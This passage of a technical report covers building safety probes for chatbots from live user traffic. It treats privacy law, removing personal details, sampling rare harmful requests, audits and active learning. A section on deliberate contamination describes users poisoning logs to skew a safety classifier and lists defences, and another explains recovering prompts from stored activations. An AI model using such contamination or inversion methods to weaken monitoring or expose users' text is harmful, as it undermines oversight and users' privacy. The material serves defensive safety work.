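The Opinion expressly excludes special categories and the compatibility of purposes, so it settles neither question for probes. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that would help developers. One would confirm that they can rely on legitimate interest for AI, subject to the balancing test and a right to object. Another would allow some special-category data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to keep them out. A third would narrow the definition of personal data, but in February 2026 the Board and the EU's data protection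 supervisor urged legislators to reject that change. Developers cannot rely on any of these amendments until the European Parliament and the Council adopt them, and the final text may differ.

If the developer relies on legitimate interest to process conversations, users can also object and demand erasure unless the developer has compelling grounds to continue. The developer normally has one month to answer, or three for complex requests. To erase an exchange, it should delete the text, the label and any stored activations. A probe is easier to correct than a language model because the developer can leave the exchange out of the next training run, which takes hours at most. A training set with no link to accounts protects users better against misuse, but the developer then cannot find one person's data to delete it unless that person supplies enough of the text.

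### United States law

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. A company's promises matter more there, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices. In several settlements, including one with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, it made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. A developer that retrained a probe on users' chats after telling them it would not train on those chats would risk having to delete the probe as well as the data.

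Some states go further. Californians can demand that companies delete their data, with exceptions for security and other purposes, and Washington restricts the use of consumer health data beyond what the requested service needs. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions a separate policy for users in states with health data laws who connect health apps to Claude. The federal health privacy law covers hospitals and insurers, which pass its restrictions on to AI providers by contract.

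### Removing personal details

A developer that is allowed to use a conversation still has to limit the risks of using it. The usual first step is to run a detector that replaces names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers with placeholders. The chance that it misses something grows with the number of details in the conversation. If a detector finds 95% of personal details and its errors are independent, about 40% of conversations with ten details would keep at least one (1 − 0.95^10). Some identifying details also have no recognisable format, such as "the only vet in our village", which could identify a person to the neighbours.

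Removing personal details also changes the probe's input. Replacing a name in the first line can alter every activation that follows. A developer that trains on edited text has to rerun the language model to compute new activations, and the probe will later run on unedited text. If only the live examples contain a placeholder such as NAME, the probe can also more easily learn to distinguish live traffic from curated data instead of benign conversations from harmful ones. Replacing each name with another realistic name avoids the placeholder, and editing the curated data in the same way removes this difference between the two sources.

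Some harmful requests can be recognised partly by the details that the software removes. For example, a request to find out where a former partner lives differs from a request for directions to a museum partly because it names a private person. Attack code contains internet addresses and passwords, which the software may also remove. A developer could test the effect by scoring the same labelled exchanges with and without the removals, and then keep the types of detail whose removal changes the scores most.

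### Storing activations instead of text

A developer could store only the activations instead of the text, since training needs nothing else, but activations can reveal the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about how models are built and trained, different prompts almost always produce different activations. They compared billions of pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair with the same activations.

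They also describe an algorithm that recovers the prompt. It tries candidates for the first token, computes the activation each would produce, and keeps the one that matches the stored vector. It then repeats this for each later token, using the tokens already recovered. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 1,000-token conversation would take at most 100 million checks, and the algorithm reduces that number by trying likely candidates first. The attacker needs the language model's weights and the activation of every token. The developer has both, so for the developer, storing the activations is equivalent to storing the conversation.

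Storing one average per conversation reveals less than storing every token's activations, and it is enough for a probe that averages over tokens. But it is not safe for short messages. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, each from a single vector. Their vectors came from models built to summarise text as numbers, so the rate may differ for averaged activations. An average over thousands of tokens is probably much harder to reverse.

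Activations also take up more space than text. With vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, one layer's activations for a 1,000-token conversation take about 8 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the text. The 100,000 exchanges of the running example would take roughly 0.8 terabytes for one layer and 38 terabytes for all 46 layers of the model that Cunningham and colleagues considered. The developer also needs the text to recompute the activations after a model update.

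Stored activations therefore need the same access rules and deletion dates as the conversations they came from. Their main advantage is that an employee who opens the file cannot read it.

### Short retention and labelling on the spot

Deleting conversations early leaves less text for thieves, courts or curious employees to obtain. A developer could sample traffic, have a language model label it, train the probe, and delete everything except the new probe weights within 30 days. It could not then correct labels when its policy changes, investigate a strange error months later, or train a probe for the next model on the same conversations. A small set of conversations that users have agreed to share for longer would meet some of these needs.

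The judge can also run in the environment where the provider already processes the conversation, so that only the label leaves that environment. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work this way, although their purpose is to detect misuse. Tetali's talk about such systems at OpenAI, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists open problems, including where to draw the boundary of trust, how users can appeal, and how to handle incidents and software updates. Appeals are especially difficult if nobody at the provider can read the conversation.

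Labels alone cannot retrain a probe, which also needs the activations. The environment could compute the training update itself and send that out. For the linear probe with the cross-entropy loss, the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) for a single exchange is

(p − y) x̄

where p is the probe's score, y the label and x̄ the exchange's average activation. The update is x̄ multiplied by one number, so sending it out reveals the activation up to its scale. The environment should therefore add up the updates from many exchanges before releasing anything.

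### Clio and other aggregate statistics

A summary of the traffic is enough for some decisions. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) uses a language model to extract attributes such as topic and language from each conversation. It groups similar conversations, uses the model to describe each group without private details, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Clio leaves out groups with too few accounts or conversations, and the model also checks for descriptions that could identify someone. On synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the topic distribution with 94% accuracy.

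Clio can show a developer which topics cause false positives in its probe. If a large share of the conversations in a group about role-playing games triggers the probe, employees can see the pattern without reading any chats, then write benign role-playing examples. But the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare harm. Fifty harmful exchanges spread over twenty topics would average two or three per topic, probably too few to meet that minimum.

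### Differentially private training

A trained probe could itself reveal something about its training data. Differential privacy limits how much. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one exchange, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy requires every training result to be almost equally likely whether or not a particular exchange was in the training set. The parameter ε limits how much the probabilities can differ, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, they can differ by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance δ. The definition protects one exchange at a time, so a person with twenty exchanges in the dataset gets much weaker protection unless the developer treats all twenty as a unit.

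Abadi and colleagues introduced the standard training method in 2016. At each step, the developer shortens any exchange's gradient that is longer than a limit C, sums the gradients, and adds random noise proportional to C. A small classifier needs less noise in total than a large network because it has fewer weights.

Rare harmful examples are still a problem. Suppose a linear probe with 4,096 weights is trained for 100 steps, each using all of the assumed 100,000 exchanges, with privacy targets of ε = 1 and δ = one in a million. Under a standard bound, the noise added to each weight at each step needs a standard deviation of about 54C. Over the whole run, the noise adds up to a vector of length about 35,000C, while the 50 harmful exchanges together can contribute at most 50 × 100 × C = 5,000C. The probe could still learn something from these exchanges, because the total noise in any one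 direction has a standard deviation of about 540C, but the noise in the other directions would disturb its scores.

The calculation is much more favourable if most harmful examples come from curated data, which contain no user's secrets. Five thousand curated harmful examples could contribute up to 500,000C, and the noise has to hide only the live exchanges. Differential privacy therefore suits a training set in which live traffic supplies mostly benign examples. It would most limit what the probe learns from the rare harmful exchanges that a developer most wants from live traffic.

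A formal privacy guarantee may also be a low priority, because a thief would learn far more from the stored conversations than from the probe. The linear probe has 4,097 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can hold about two thirds of a bit per training exchange. Even a probe on all 46 layers could hold only 30 bits per exchange, or about four letters. A formal guarantee still has some value because an unusual exchange can leave a larger trace than the average one.

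### Synthetic data modelled on traffic

Developers can also use aggregate statistics to guide synthetic data. If Clio or a simple count shows that 15% of traffic is debugging in Python and that the median conversation has 2,000 tokens, the developer can have a language model write conversations with the same mix. This corrects known differences from real traffic in topic, length and language, but it can't add kinds of requests that nobody has noticed, and the conversations will reflect the style of the model that wrote them.

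Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and the Japanese internet company Rakuten used a version of this approach in 2025 to build probes that detect personal details in messages to Rakuten's AI assistant. They trained the probes on synthetic messages because privacy rules kept customers' messages out of training, but they still had to test the probes on real messages to find out whether they worked.

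Personal details are also well suited to synthetic data, because details such as addresses have a familiar form and software can generate millions of them. It is harder to invent the ways people disguise requests for help with cyberattacks. Synthetic data gave McKenzie and colleagues' probes a good start, but a few dozen examples from the target domain still improved them. A developer could follow the same order with live traffic, using synthetic data for most of the training and asking for real conversations only where tests on a small, consented sample show that the probe fails.

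### How much traffic does safety justify?

Anthropic made the most direct case for broad use in 2025, when it told consumers that sharing their chats would make its harm detection "more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations" (quoted in *Anthropic users face a new choice*). Fewer false flags matter to users because a probe trained without ordinary requests interrupts innocent people. Respecting every opt-out would also let attackers keep their methods out of the training data.

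Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online terms, describes the 2025 change as a move to an opt-out model with an exception for flagged content. Privacy groups object to opt-out systems in general. The Austrian organisation noyb holds that companies need people's active consent before training AI on their data, and it threatened Meta with legal action in 2025. That May, a German appeals court refused to stop Meta from training on public posts on the legal basis of legitimate interest. Private conversations with a chatbot are more sensitive than public posts, so the ruling gives developers limited support for training on them. The most practical objection comes from business customers, many of whom have promised their own clients confidentiality.

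The dispute over the flagged exception depends heavily on what counts as a flag. In the running example, if every exchange that the probe escalates counts, 1,045 conversations become available, about 96% of them harmless. Some of the harmless ones will be about health or crime, because those subjects resemble the ones the probe looks for. If only exchanges that the second classifier confirms count, about 95 become available, and nearly half of those are harmful. The narrower reading protects about 950 harmless exchanges from use, but the developer loses most of its hard negatives.

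A rough count also suggests how many harmful examples would be lost to opt-outs. Suppose that 30% of users opt out and send 30% of the harmful exchanges, or 15 of the 50. The probe flags 13 or 14 of these, which the exception makes available. The other one or two are unavailable, though they would be especially useful because they are among the five that the probe missed. The loss grows if attackers opt out more often than other users. The 70% of users who don't opt out supply more benign examples than a probe needs.

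This favours a narrow exception. A developer can take its random sample from users who allow training, and add exchanges from consumers who don't only after a second classifier has confirmed the flag. It can write its own hard negatives from aggregate descriptions of the false alarms. A developer that screens for biological weapons might accept the wider exception, since one missed attack could outweigh many intrusions on privacy, but it should say so plainly in its terms.

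### Decisions for three conversations

Suppose a consumer who has opted out of training asks whether grapefruit is dangerous with a particular heart medicine, and no classifier flags the conversation. Under Anthropic's terms the company can't train on it, and in Europe the health information would be a second obstacle. The deployed probe may still score the conversation, and the developer can count it in an overall flag rate. It is doubtful whether the developer may use it to choose a new threshold, because the threshold is part of what the developer fits. The developer should leave the conversation out and use similar questions from users who allow training.

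In another example, an engineer at a bank with a zero-data-retention agreement pastes in malware and asks how it works. The probe flags the request, although analysing malware is the engineer's job. The provider receives at most a limited signal, while the bank's security team can see from its own logs that this was a false alarm. The exchange would be a good hard negative, but the provider has neither the text nor permission to train on it. It can ask the bank to share the exchange or to write a similar one without confidential code. If the bank declines, the provider can commission malware questions from security experts.

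Finally, suppose a consumer asks for an email that would trick a former colleague into revealing a password, names the colleague, and mentions being treated for depression. The safety system flags the conversation, and a second classifier confirms the flag. Anthropic's terms allow it to train a safety classifier on the exchange even if the user has opted out. The developer should first remove the user ID, replace the colleague's name with another realistic one, and cut the sentence about depression, which the probe doesn't need. It should then recompute the activations from the edited text and have the exchange labelled. The training copy should have its own deletion date, well before Anthropic's two-year limit.

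If the user later asks the developer to erase the conversation, the developer may have grounds to keep the original to investigate the account, but those grounds do not automatically cover training. Unless the developer can show a compelling reason to keep the training copy, it should delete that copy, along with its label and activations, and train the next probe without it.

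## Sampling traffic when harmful requests are rare

Once a developer knows which conversations it may use, it has to choose which ones to label. The simplest method is random sampling, which gives every exchange the same chance of selection. In the running example, which assumes 100,000 exchanges, a random sample of 5,000 would contain 2.5 harmful ones on average.

The other 4,997 or so are a good collection of benign examples. A topic that makes up 1% of traffic appears about 50 times, in the lengths and formats users send, even if nobody at the company knew the topic existed. The sample is also large enough to measure a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.3 percentage points.

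Two or three exchanges, however, are too few to train a probe on the variety of harmful requests, and there is an 8% chance that the sample contains no harmful exchanges.

### Labelling more of what the probe escalates

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. A cascade already provides two strata, the exchanges the probe escalates and the rest. Suppose the current probe has a looser threshold than the one in the first example and escalates 5,500 of the 100,000 exchanges, including 45 of the 50 harmful ones. The 5.5% escalation rate matches what Cunningham and colleagues measured, but the figure of 45 harmful exchanges is an assumption.

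If the developer labels 5,000 of the escalated exchanges, chosen at random, it finds about 41 harmful ones, or one for every 122 labels instead of one for every 2,000. Many of the benign exchanges in this stratum are hard negatives, which the developer also needs to train a probe.

The assumed probe makes harmful exchanges about 16 times as common among the labelled examples as in the traffic overall. This is somewhat optimistic compared with results from Pinterest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's system for estimating each day what share of views goes to forbidden content. In three policy areas, the system's risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

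Instead of two strata, Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection, proportional to

C(s + ε)

where C is the number of views, s the risk score and ε a small constant. For chatbot exchanges, C would be 1. The constant keeps every item's chance above zero, so a low score never rules an item out.

A developer could favour high scores more strongly by raising s to a power. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the plain score instead of ignoring it narrowed the confidence interval for prevalence by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by a further 15% or so, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score. When high scores are favoured that strongly, the few violations with low scores almost never enter the sample, and each one that does changes the estimate enormously.

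### What an audit of the remaining traffic can establish

The five harmful exchanges that the probe missed are among the 94,500 that it did not escalate. The developer can look for them by labelling a random 2,000 of those exchanges, but a sample of this size would contain only 0.1 of the missed exchanges on average, and there is a 90% chance that it would contain none.

An audit that finds no harmful exchanges still limits how many the probe can have missed. If a share q of the stratum is harmful, an audit of n exchanges finds none with probability (1 − q)^n. This probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths in a short series of operations.

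For 2,000 audited exchanges, the limit is 0.15%, or about 142 of the 94,500. At 95% confidence, the probe may have missed up to 142 harmful exchanges, and its recall could be as low as 45/187, or 24%. To establish a recall of at least 50%, the developer would have to audit 6,300 exchanges and find no harmful ones. If the probe had missed only five harmful exchanges, an audit of that size would still have about a 29% chance of finding at least one of them and so failing to establish that recall.

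Larger platforms have the same difficulty. Meta's *prevalence metric* gives only an upper limit for violations that people view very rarely, because a precise estimate would need too many labels.

A developer usually has evidence besides the audit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge in the estimate, because deliberately cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose that tests on known attacks lead the developer to expect five missed exchanges, with larger numbers steadily less likely (an exponential distribution). The 95% upper limit is then 15 before the audit and about 14 after an audit that finds no missed exchanges. This is more plausible than the limit of 142 from the audit alone, but it depends almost entirely on the tests on known attacks. If users have found an attack that those tests don't include, the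 estimate will be wrong, and an audit of 2,000 exchanges will probably not correct it.

### Inverse-probability weights

A stratified sample contains far too many suspicious exchanges to represent the traffic as a whole. To correct for this, the developer gives each labelled exchange a weight equal to 1 divided by its probability of selection. Each audited exchange then stands for 94,500/2,000, or about 47 exchanges, while each labelled escalated exchange stands for 1.1. The estimated number of harmful exchanges in the traffic is

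1.1 × (harmful exchanges found among those escalated) + 47.25 × (harmful exchanges found in the audit).

If 41 harmful exchanges are found among the escalated exchanges and none in the audit, the estimated total is 45 and the probe's estimated recall is 100%. Finding one in the audit raises the estimated total to 92 and lowers the estimated recall to 49%. In this example, the true total is 50 and the true recall is 90%. The method is unbiased because its estimates of the total average 50 over many samples, but an individual estimate will usually be near 45 and occasionally near 92 or above.

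The developer should therefore have a person read every exchange the judge marks as harmful in the audit. If the judge wrongly marked one benign exchange in 1,000 as harmful, the audit would produce two false positives and the estimate would rise by about 94. Pinterest takes a similar precaution when its measured prevalence changes suspiciously. It relabels the same items and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts.

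Weights that work well for estimating rates can make training worse. One harmful exchange from the audit would count for more than all 41 from the escalated stratum together, so the probe would fit the peculiarities of that single conversation. A developer can keep the full weights for estimating rates and use smaller ones in training.

Unequal weights also make a sample less informative about traffic in general. For a question unrelated to the probe's score, such as what share of exchanges is in Portuguese, the 7,000 labels are about as informative as 2,240 random ones. This figure comes from a standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

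### How to divide the labels between the strata

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) examines how a social media company could estimate its moderation system's recall with few labels. In its simulation, a keyword filter moderated 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. A company would discover this low recall only by labelling comments that the filter had let through.

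They grouped those comments by the score of a second classifier. The best versions of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label a random sample from every group.

To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the number of labels in each stratum should be proportional to

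N √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of exchanges in the stratum and p the share that is harmful. In the running example, this gives about 42% of the labels to the escalated stratum and 58% to the audit. The table compares three ways to spend 7,000 labels.

| | Harmful exchanges found, on average | Typical error in the estimated total of 50 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 3.5 | 26 |
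| 5,000 escalated, 2,000 audited | 41 | 15 |
| 2,900 escalated, 4,100 audited | 24 | 12 |

Moving 2,100 labels to the audit makes the estimate slightly more precise but loses 17 harmful training examples. A developer that mainly wants to retrain its probe should accept the less precise estimate.

The formula also requires p, which the developer doesn't know. Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample in each stratum, adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative so that no stratum appears to have zero variance. This works less well when harm is extremely rare. With a pilot of 500 exchanges per stratum, the imaginary positive would make harm in the unescalated traffic seem nearly 40 times as common as it is, and the formula would allocate almost 90% of the labels to that traffic. At such low rates, it is better to fix the size of the audit in advance.

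The developer can also divide the unescalated stratum further, for instance by probe score, and sample more from just below the threshold. This overlaps with choosing examples by the probe's uncertainty. Exchanges reported by users and exchanges from accounts banned for other reasons can form separate strata. Selection for these strata doesn't depend on the probe's score, so they may contain attacks that the probe consistently misses.

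### Selective labels

Without an audit, a developer that labels only the exchanges its probe escalates would find 45 harmful ones, all caught by the probe, and wrongly conclude that the probe's recall was 100%. Retraining on the same labels would not correct the mistake.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court must release a defendant to learn whether they return for the hearing. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem to 1983 work in medicine on verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, often those whose first test looked suspicious. D'Amour (2025) states the problem more generally in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writing that the evaluation data come from the same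 decision system that one hopes to improve.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which selective labels are enough to determine a system's performance. The first is that labels are missing at random, meaning an exchange's chance of being labelled depends only on recorded features, such as the probe's score, and not also on whether the exchange is harmful. The second is overlap, meaning every kind of exchange has some chance of being labelled. If either condition fails, the data may only narrow performance to a range.

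A random audit meets both conditions for all the exchanges in the log. Interesting cases that analysts happened to notice meet neither condition, because nobody knows how likely the analysts were to notice each one. These cases can still be good training examples, but the developer should leave them out of any estimate.

Lenders have studied the problem most thoroughly, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Guessing this outcome is called reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check such guesses in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because the online lender Monedo had approved some loans at random.

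A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUROC of 0.798 on the randomly approved loans. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the whole population raised this to 0.804. The paper's own method, which guesses labels for selected rejected applicants, reached 0.817. Assuming that every rejected applicant would default lowered the AUROC from 0.798 to 0.668.

The corresponding shortcut for a probe is to treat every exchange it doesn't escalate as benign. This is much safer, because only five of the 94,500 unescalated exchanges in the running example are harmful, whereas Monedo accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants and so must have turned away many who would have repaid.

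Correcting the evaluation helped more than correcting the training. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUROC from accepted applicants alone, the typical error was 0.123. Including rejected applicants with probable labels reduced it to 0.011. Reweighting the accepted applicants gave an error of 0.128, and Kozodoi and colleagues point out that reweighting can't fill regions that contain only rejected applicants. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) likewise argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the usual corrections often fail even when the data record every relevant factor.

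An audit is therefore worth doing even though it will rarely add a harmful example to the training set. It also costs a developer less than it costs a lender, which must risk money on each loan it grants at random. The developer pays only to label exchanges that have already taken place.

This advantage disappears when a safety system stops an answer partway. Nobody then knows whether the full answer would have been harmful, which matters for a probe that scores responses. The developer can let the model finish a random sample of the stopped answers in a closed environment and label the results without sending them to users.

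### Gaps and repetition in the logs

Blocked exchanges are the most serious omission from a training log that contains only completed conversations. If the safety system blocks the 45 harmful exchanges that the probe escalates, only five remain in about 100,000, and the developer would retrain the probe on data missing most of the harmful exchanges. The developer should log blocked and refused requests as a separate stratum, with the reason for each. Banned accounts also disappear from later traffic, so their old conversations may be the only record of how persistent attackers work.

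The sample also omits customers whose data the developer may not use. If these include banks and hospitals, the sample will contain too little of their kind of work, and reweighting cannot make up for a group with no examples. The developer should therefore not claim that its measured rates apply to those customers.

Very long conversations are also rare in a random sample. One probe design from Kramár and colleagues flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of extremely long ones, which they made by adding whole code repositories to users' coding requests. Sampling long conversations separately would reveal such a failure with a few dozen labels.

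The same applies to less common languages. A language with 1% of traffic contributes about 50 exchanges to a random sample of 5,000. If the probe flags none of them, its false positive rate in that language could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, and it takes about 300 benign exchanges with no flags to bring that limit down to 1%. Harmful examples have to come from curated data, because at the assumed prevalence all 100,000 exchanges would contain an average of only 0.5 harmful ones in that language.

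Heavy users can take up too many of the labels. If one company's script sends 4,000 of the 100,000 exchanges, about 200 of 5,000 random labels will go to its traffic, and most of those will add nothing new to the probe's training data. The developer can instead sample accounts first and then a few exchanges from each. Pinterest considers a similar two-stage design for estimating how many of its users see forbidden content.

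Exchanges from the same account are often similar, so they provide less information than the same number from different accounts. With m exchanges per account and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the number of labels divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 5,000 labels with ten per account and a correlation of 0.3, it is about 1,350. The rule of three also assumes independent exchanges, so its upper limit is too low if most of the audited exchanges come from a few accounts.

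Harmful exchanges can be just as repetitive. If one attacker sent 30 of the 45 that the probe escalated, about 27 of the 41 labelled exchanges would be versions of the same attempt.

Near-duplicates also come from different accounts, for example when many people paste in the same prompt template. The developer can find them by comparing short word sequences or vectors that represent the meaning of the text. It should train on one or a few copies of each but record how many there were, because dropping the rest without counting them would distort estimates of how common harm or false alarms are.

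### Deliberate contamination

Some users may try to influence the next probe by filling the logs with chosen text. Email providers have dealt with this for years. Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages of SpamBayes, an open-source filter, could make it block so much legitimate mail that it became useless.

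Chatbot users have less influence because a judge or a human reviewer assigns the labels, but users still choose the text. Many harmless messages that use the wording of a particular attack could train the probe to classify that wording as benign, even if every label is correct. The risk is greater if the developer treats all sampled traffic as benign, because any harmful text then enters the training data with the wrong label.

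Three precautions limit this.

1. A cap on exchanges per account prevents one user from filling the sample. With a cap of five, the script that sent 4,000 exchanges would supply at most five of the 5,000 labels. Someone with 100 accounts could still supply 500, or 10%, so the developer should also apply caps to accounts that share an organisation or a payment method.
2. Deduplication removes most of the benefit of sending the same text many times. It works less well if the sender has a language model rewrite each copy.
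3. The developer can hold back suspicious clusters, such as a group of similar exchanges that appears suddenly and comes mostly from new accounts, until someone has examined them.

For the third precaution, the developer can adapt a defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed for spam filters. The developer trains one probe with the cluster and one without, compares them on a trusted set of labelled examples, and leaves the cluster out if it makes the probe worse. Fitting a probe takes little compute, so the developer can run this test on dozens of clusters. The test will detect only damage that shows up on the trusted set, so a cluster aimed at an unfamiliar kind of attack could pass.

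Holding back a cluster can also exclude useful training examples. A news event or a popular homework assignment can produce the same sudden burst of similar messages, and if the probe flags them by mistake, they are the benign examples it needs for retraining. A burst may instead be a real attack spreading among users. The developer should therefore review held clusters within days and, if the exchanges are genuine, add a few from each to the training data with the correct labels.

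## Selecting uncertain examples for labelling

Sampling by strata still leaves thousands of exchanges that a developer could label, and labelling most of them would hardly change the probe. In active learning, the developer uses the classifier's current scores to help choose which examples to label next. The developer scores a pool of unlabelled exchanges, selects a batch by some rule, labels it, retrains the probe and repeats the process. The aim is to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels than random sampling would need.

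### Selection rules

Suppose that a probe with a threshold of 0.9 gives four exchanges the scores 0.02, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99, and that the developer can afford only one label. The best-known rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the exchange whose class is least certain according to the probe. The usual measure is entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) also lists two other measures, least confidence and margin. With only two classes, all three rank exchanges in the same order, because each depends only on how far p is from 0.5.

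But this system acts at 0.9. A second rule therefore selects the exchange closest to the threshold, with the smallest |p − 0.9|.

| Score | Entropy | Distance from the threshold | Chance of harm at the assumed prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.001% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.05% |
| 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 4.7% |

Selecting by entropy picks the exchange scored 0.50, while selecting by distance from the threshold picks the one scored 0.88. A small change in the probe's weights could move the exchange scored 0.88 across the threshold, so its label is more likely to affect what the system does. If the exchange scored 0.50 is benign, as almost all exchanges are, the system already treats it correctly.

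The last column shows another weakness of entropy. The column assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities on curated data, half of it harmful, and that only the prevalence changes on live traffic. At the running example's assumed prevalence of 0.05%, there are 1,999 benign exchanges for each harmful one, so the correction divides the odds p/(1 − p) by 1,999. An exchange that scores 0.50 then has a one in 2,000 chance of being harmful, so it is almost certainly benign. With the corrected probabilities, entropy would pick the exchange that scores 0.99. A developer should correct the scores before using entropy on live traffic, or use the distance from the threshold, which doesn't need the correction.

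However, a score's distance from the threshold depends on whether it is measured before or after the sigmoid. The sigmoid squeezes high scores together, so 0.99 is the second closest to the threshold in the table, but before the sigmoid 0.50 is slightly closer (2.2 away, compared with 2.4). The developer can avoid this problem by sorting the exchanges by score and labelling equal numbers just above and just below the threshold.

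A third rule uses disagreement between classifiers. The developer trains several probes on random subsets of the training data and labels the exchanges on which their scores differ most. One version, called BALD, takes the entropy of the average score and subtracts the average entropy of the individual scores. If two probes both score an exchange 0.50, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If one scores it 0.02 and the other 0.98, the average is still 0.50, but the result is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. In the first case, the text may be ambiguous, and a label would improve the probes little. In the second, the training data don't determine the right score, so a label should help. Training ten linear probes instead of one takes little extra compute once the developer has stored the activations.

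Diversity rules compare the activations themselves. Core-Set repeatedly picks the exchange whose activation is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already selected. On live traffic, it would select many corrupted logs and unusual file formats, nearly all harmless. BADGE also accounts for uncertainty. It treats the more likely class ŷ as the true label and computes the gradient that the exchange would contribute to training. For a linear probe with score p, this gradient is (p − ŷ) times the average activation. It is short for confident scores, since p − ŷ has size 0.01 at a score of 0.99 and 0.5 at a score of 0.50. BADGE then favours gradients that are far apart, so the batch is both uncertain and varied. Because it treats scores near 0.5 as the most uncertain, it needs the same correction for prevalence as entropy.

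### OpenAI's 2022 moderation study

The main precedent on production traffic is *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published a few months before ChatGPT was released. It describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to detect sexual, hateful and violent content, self-harm and harassment. The classifier was a small fine-tuned GPT model rather than a probe, and human annotators supplied the labels.

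OpenAI first drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal details, and scored everything with its latest classifier. It then selected examples in three ways. It chose some at random from the whole sample, so that part of the training data would resemble ordinary traffic. It chose others at random from those that scored above a threshold in some category, because these were likely to contain undesired content. The rest were the examples with scores closest to 0.5. OpenAI then reweighted the selection using metadata, giving each group a weight proportional to the square root of its size. A group with 10,000 examples got ten times the weight of a group with 100, instead of a hundred times.

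To test the mix, Markov and colleagues trained two series of classifiers, both starting from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production samples and added about 2,000 of them to the training data, selected by the mix in one series and at random in the other. About 40% of the examples selected by the mix contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Each category was 10 to 22 times as common among the examples selected by the mix. Hateful threats, for example, made up 0.03% of the random examples and 0.67% of those selected by the mix, or fewer than one example in a batch of 2,000 compared with about 13.

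The mix also produced better classifiers in all eight categories, improving the area under the precision-recall curve by up to ten times in the rare ones. This measure is more sensitive to false positives than AUROC when positives are rare. Results for the rarest categories are the least certain, because the validation set had only about 5,500 production samples. Hateful threats occur at a rate of 0.03%, so a random set of that size would contain one or two.

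Markov and colleagues compared only the whole mix with random sampling, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the uncertain examples. High-scoring examples alone would have raised the share of undesired content considerably. Some subcategories remained scarce after several rounds, so the researchers had a language model write more examples based on the few they had.

In the running example, a twentyfold increase would raise the assumed rate of 0.05% to 1%, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 20 harmful exchanges instead of one. Random sampling from the escalated stratum was already assumed to give a sixteenfold increase. Choosing by uncertainty within that stratum is therefore worthwhile only if the chosen examples improve the probe more per label than random ones would.

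### Experiments with language models as annotators

Markov and colleagues planned to compare more selection rules, including diversity, which they had left out because it took too much computation. Much of the research since then has replaced human annotators with language models. No published experiment seems to compare these rules for activation probes on live traffic, so the evidence comes from other text classifiers.

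The most favourable result comes from *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), a US Federal Reserve paper. It used a language model to label texts chosen by a randomised form of uncertainty sampling, then trained five kinds of smaller classifier on those labels. The classifiers needed up to 80% fewer labels than with random sampling. That figure is the best case across several benchmarks, which may not include any class as rare as harmful requests.

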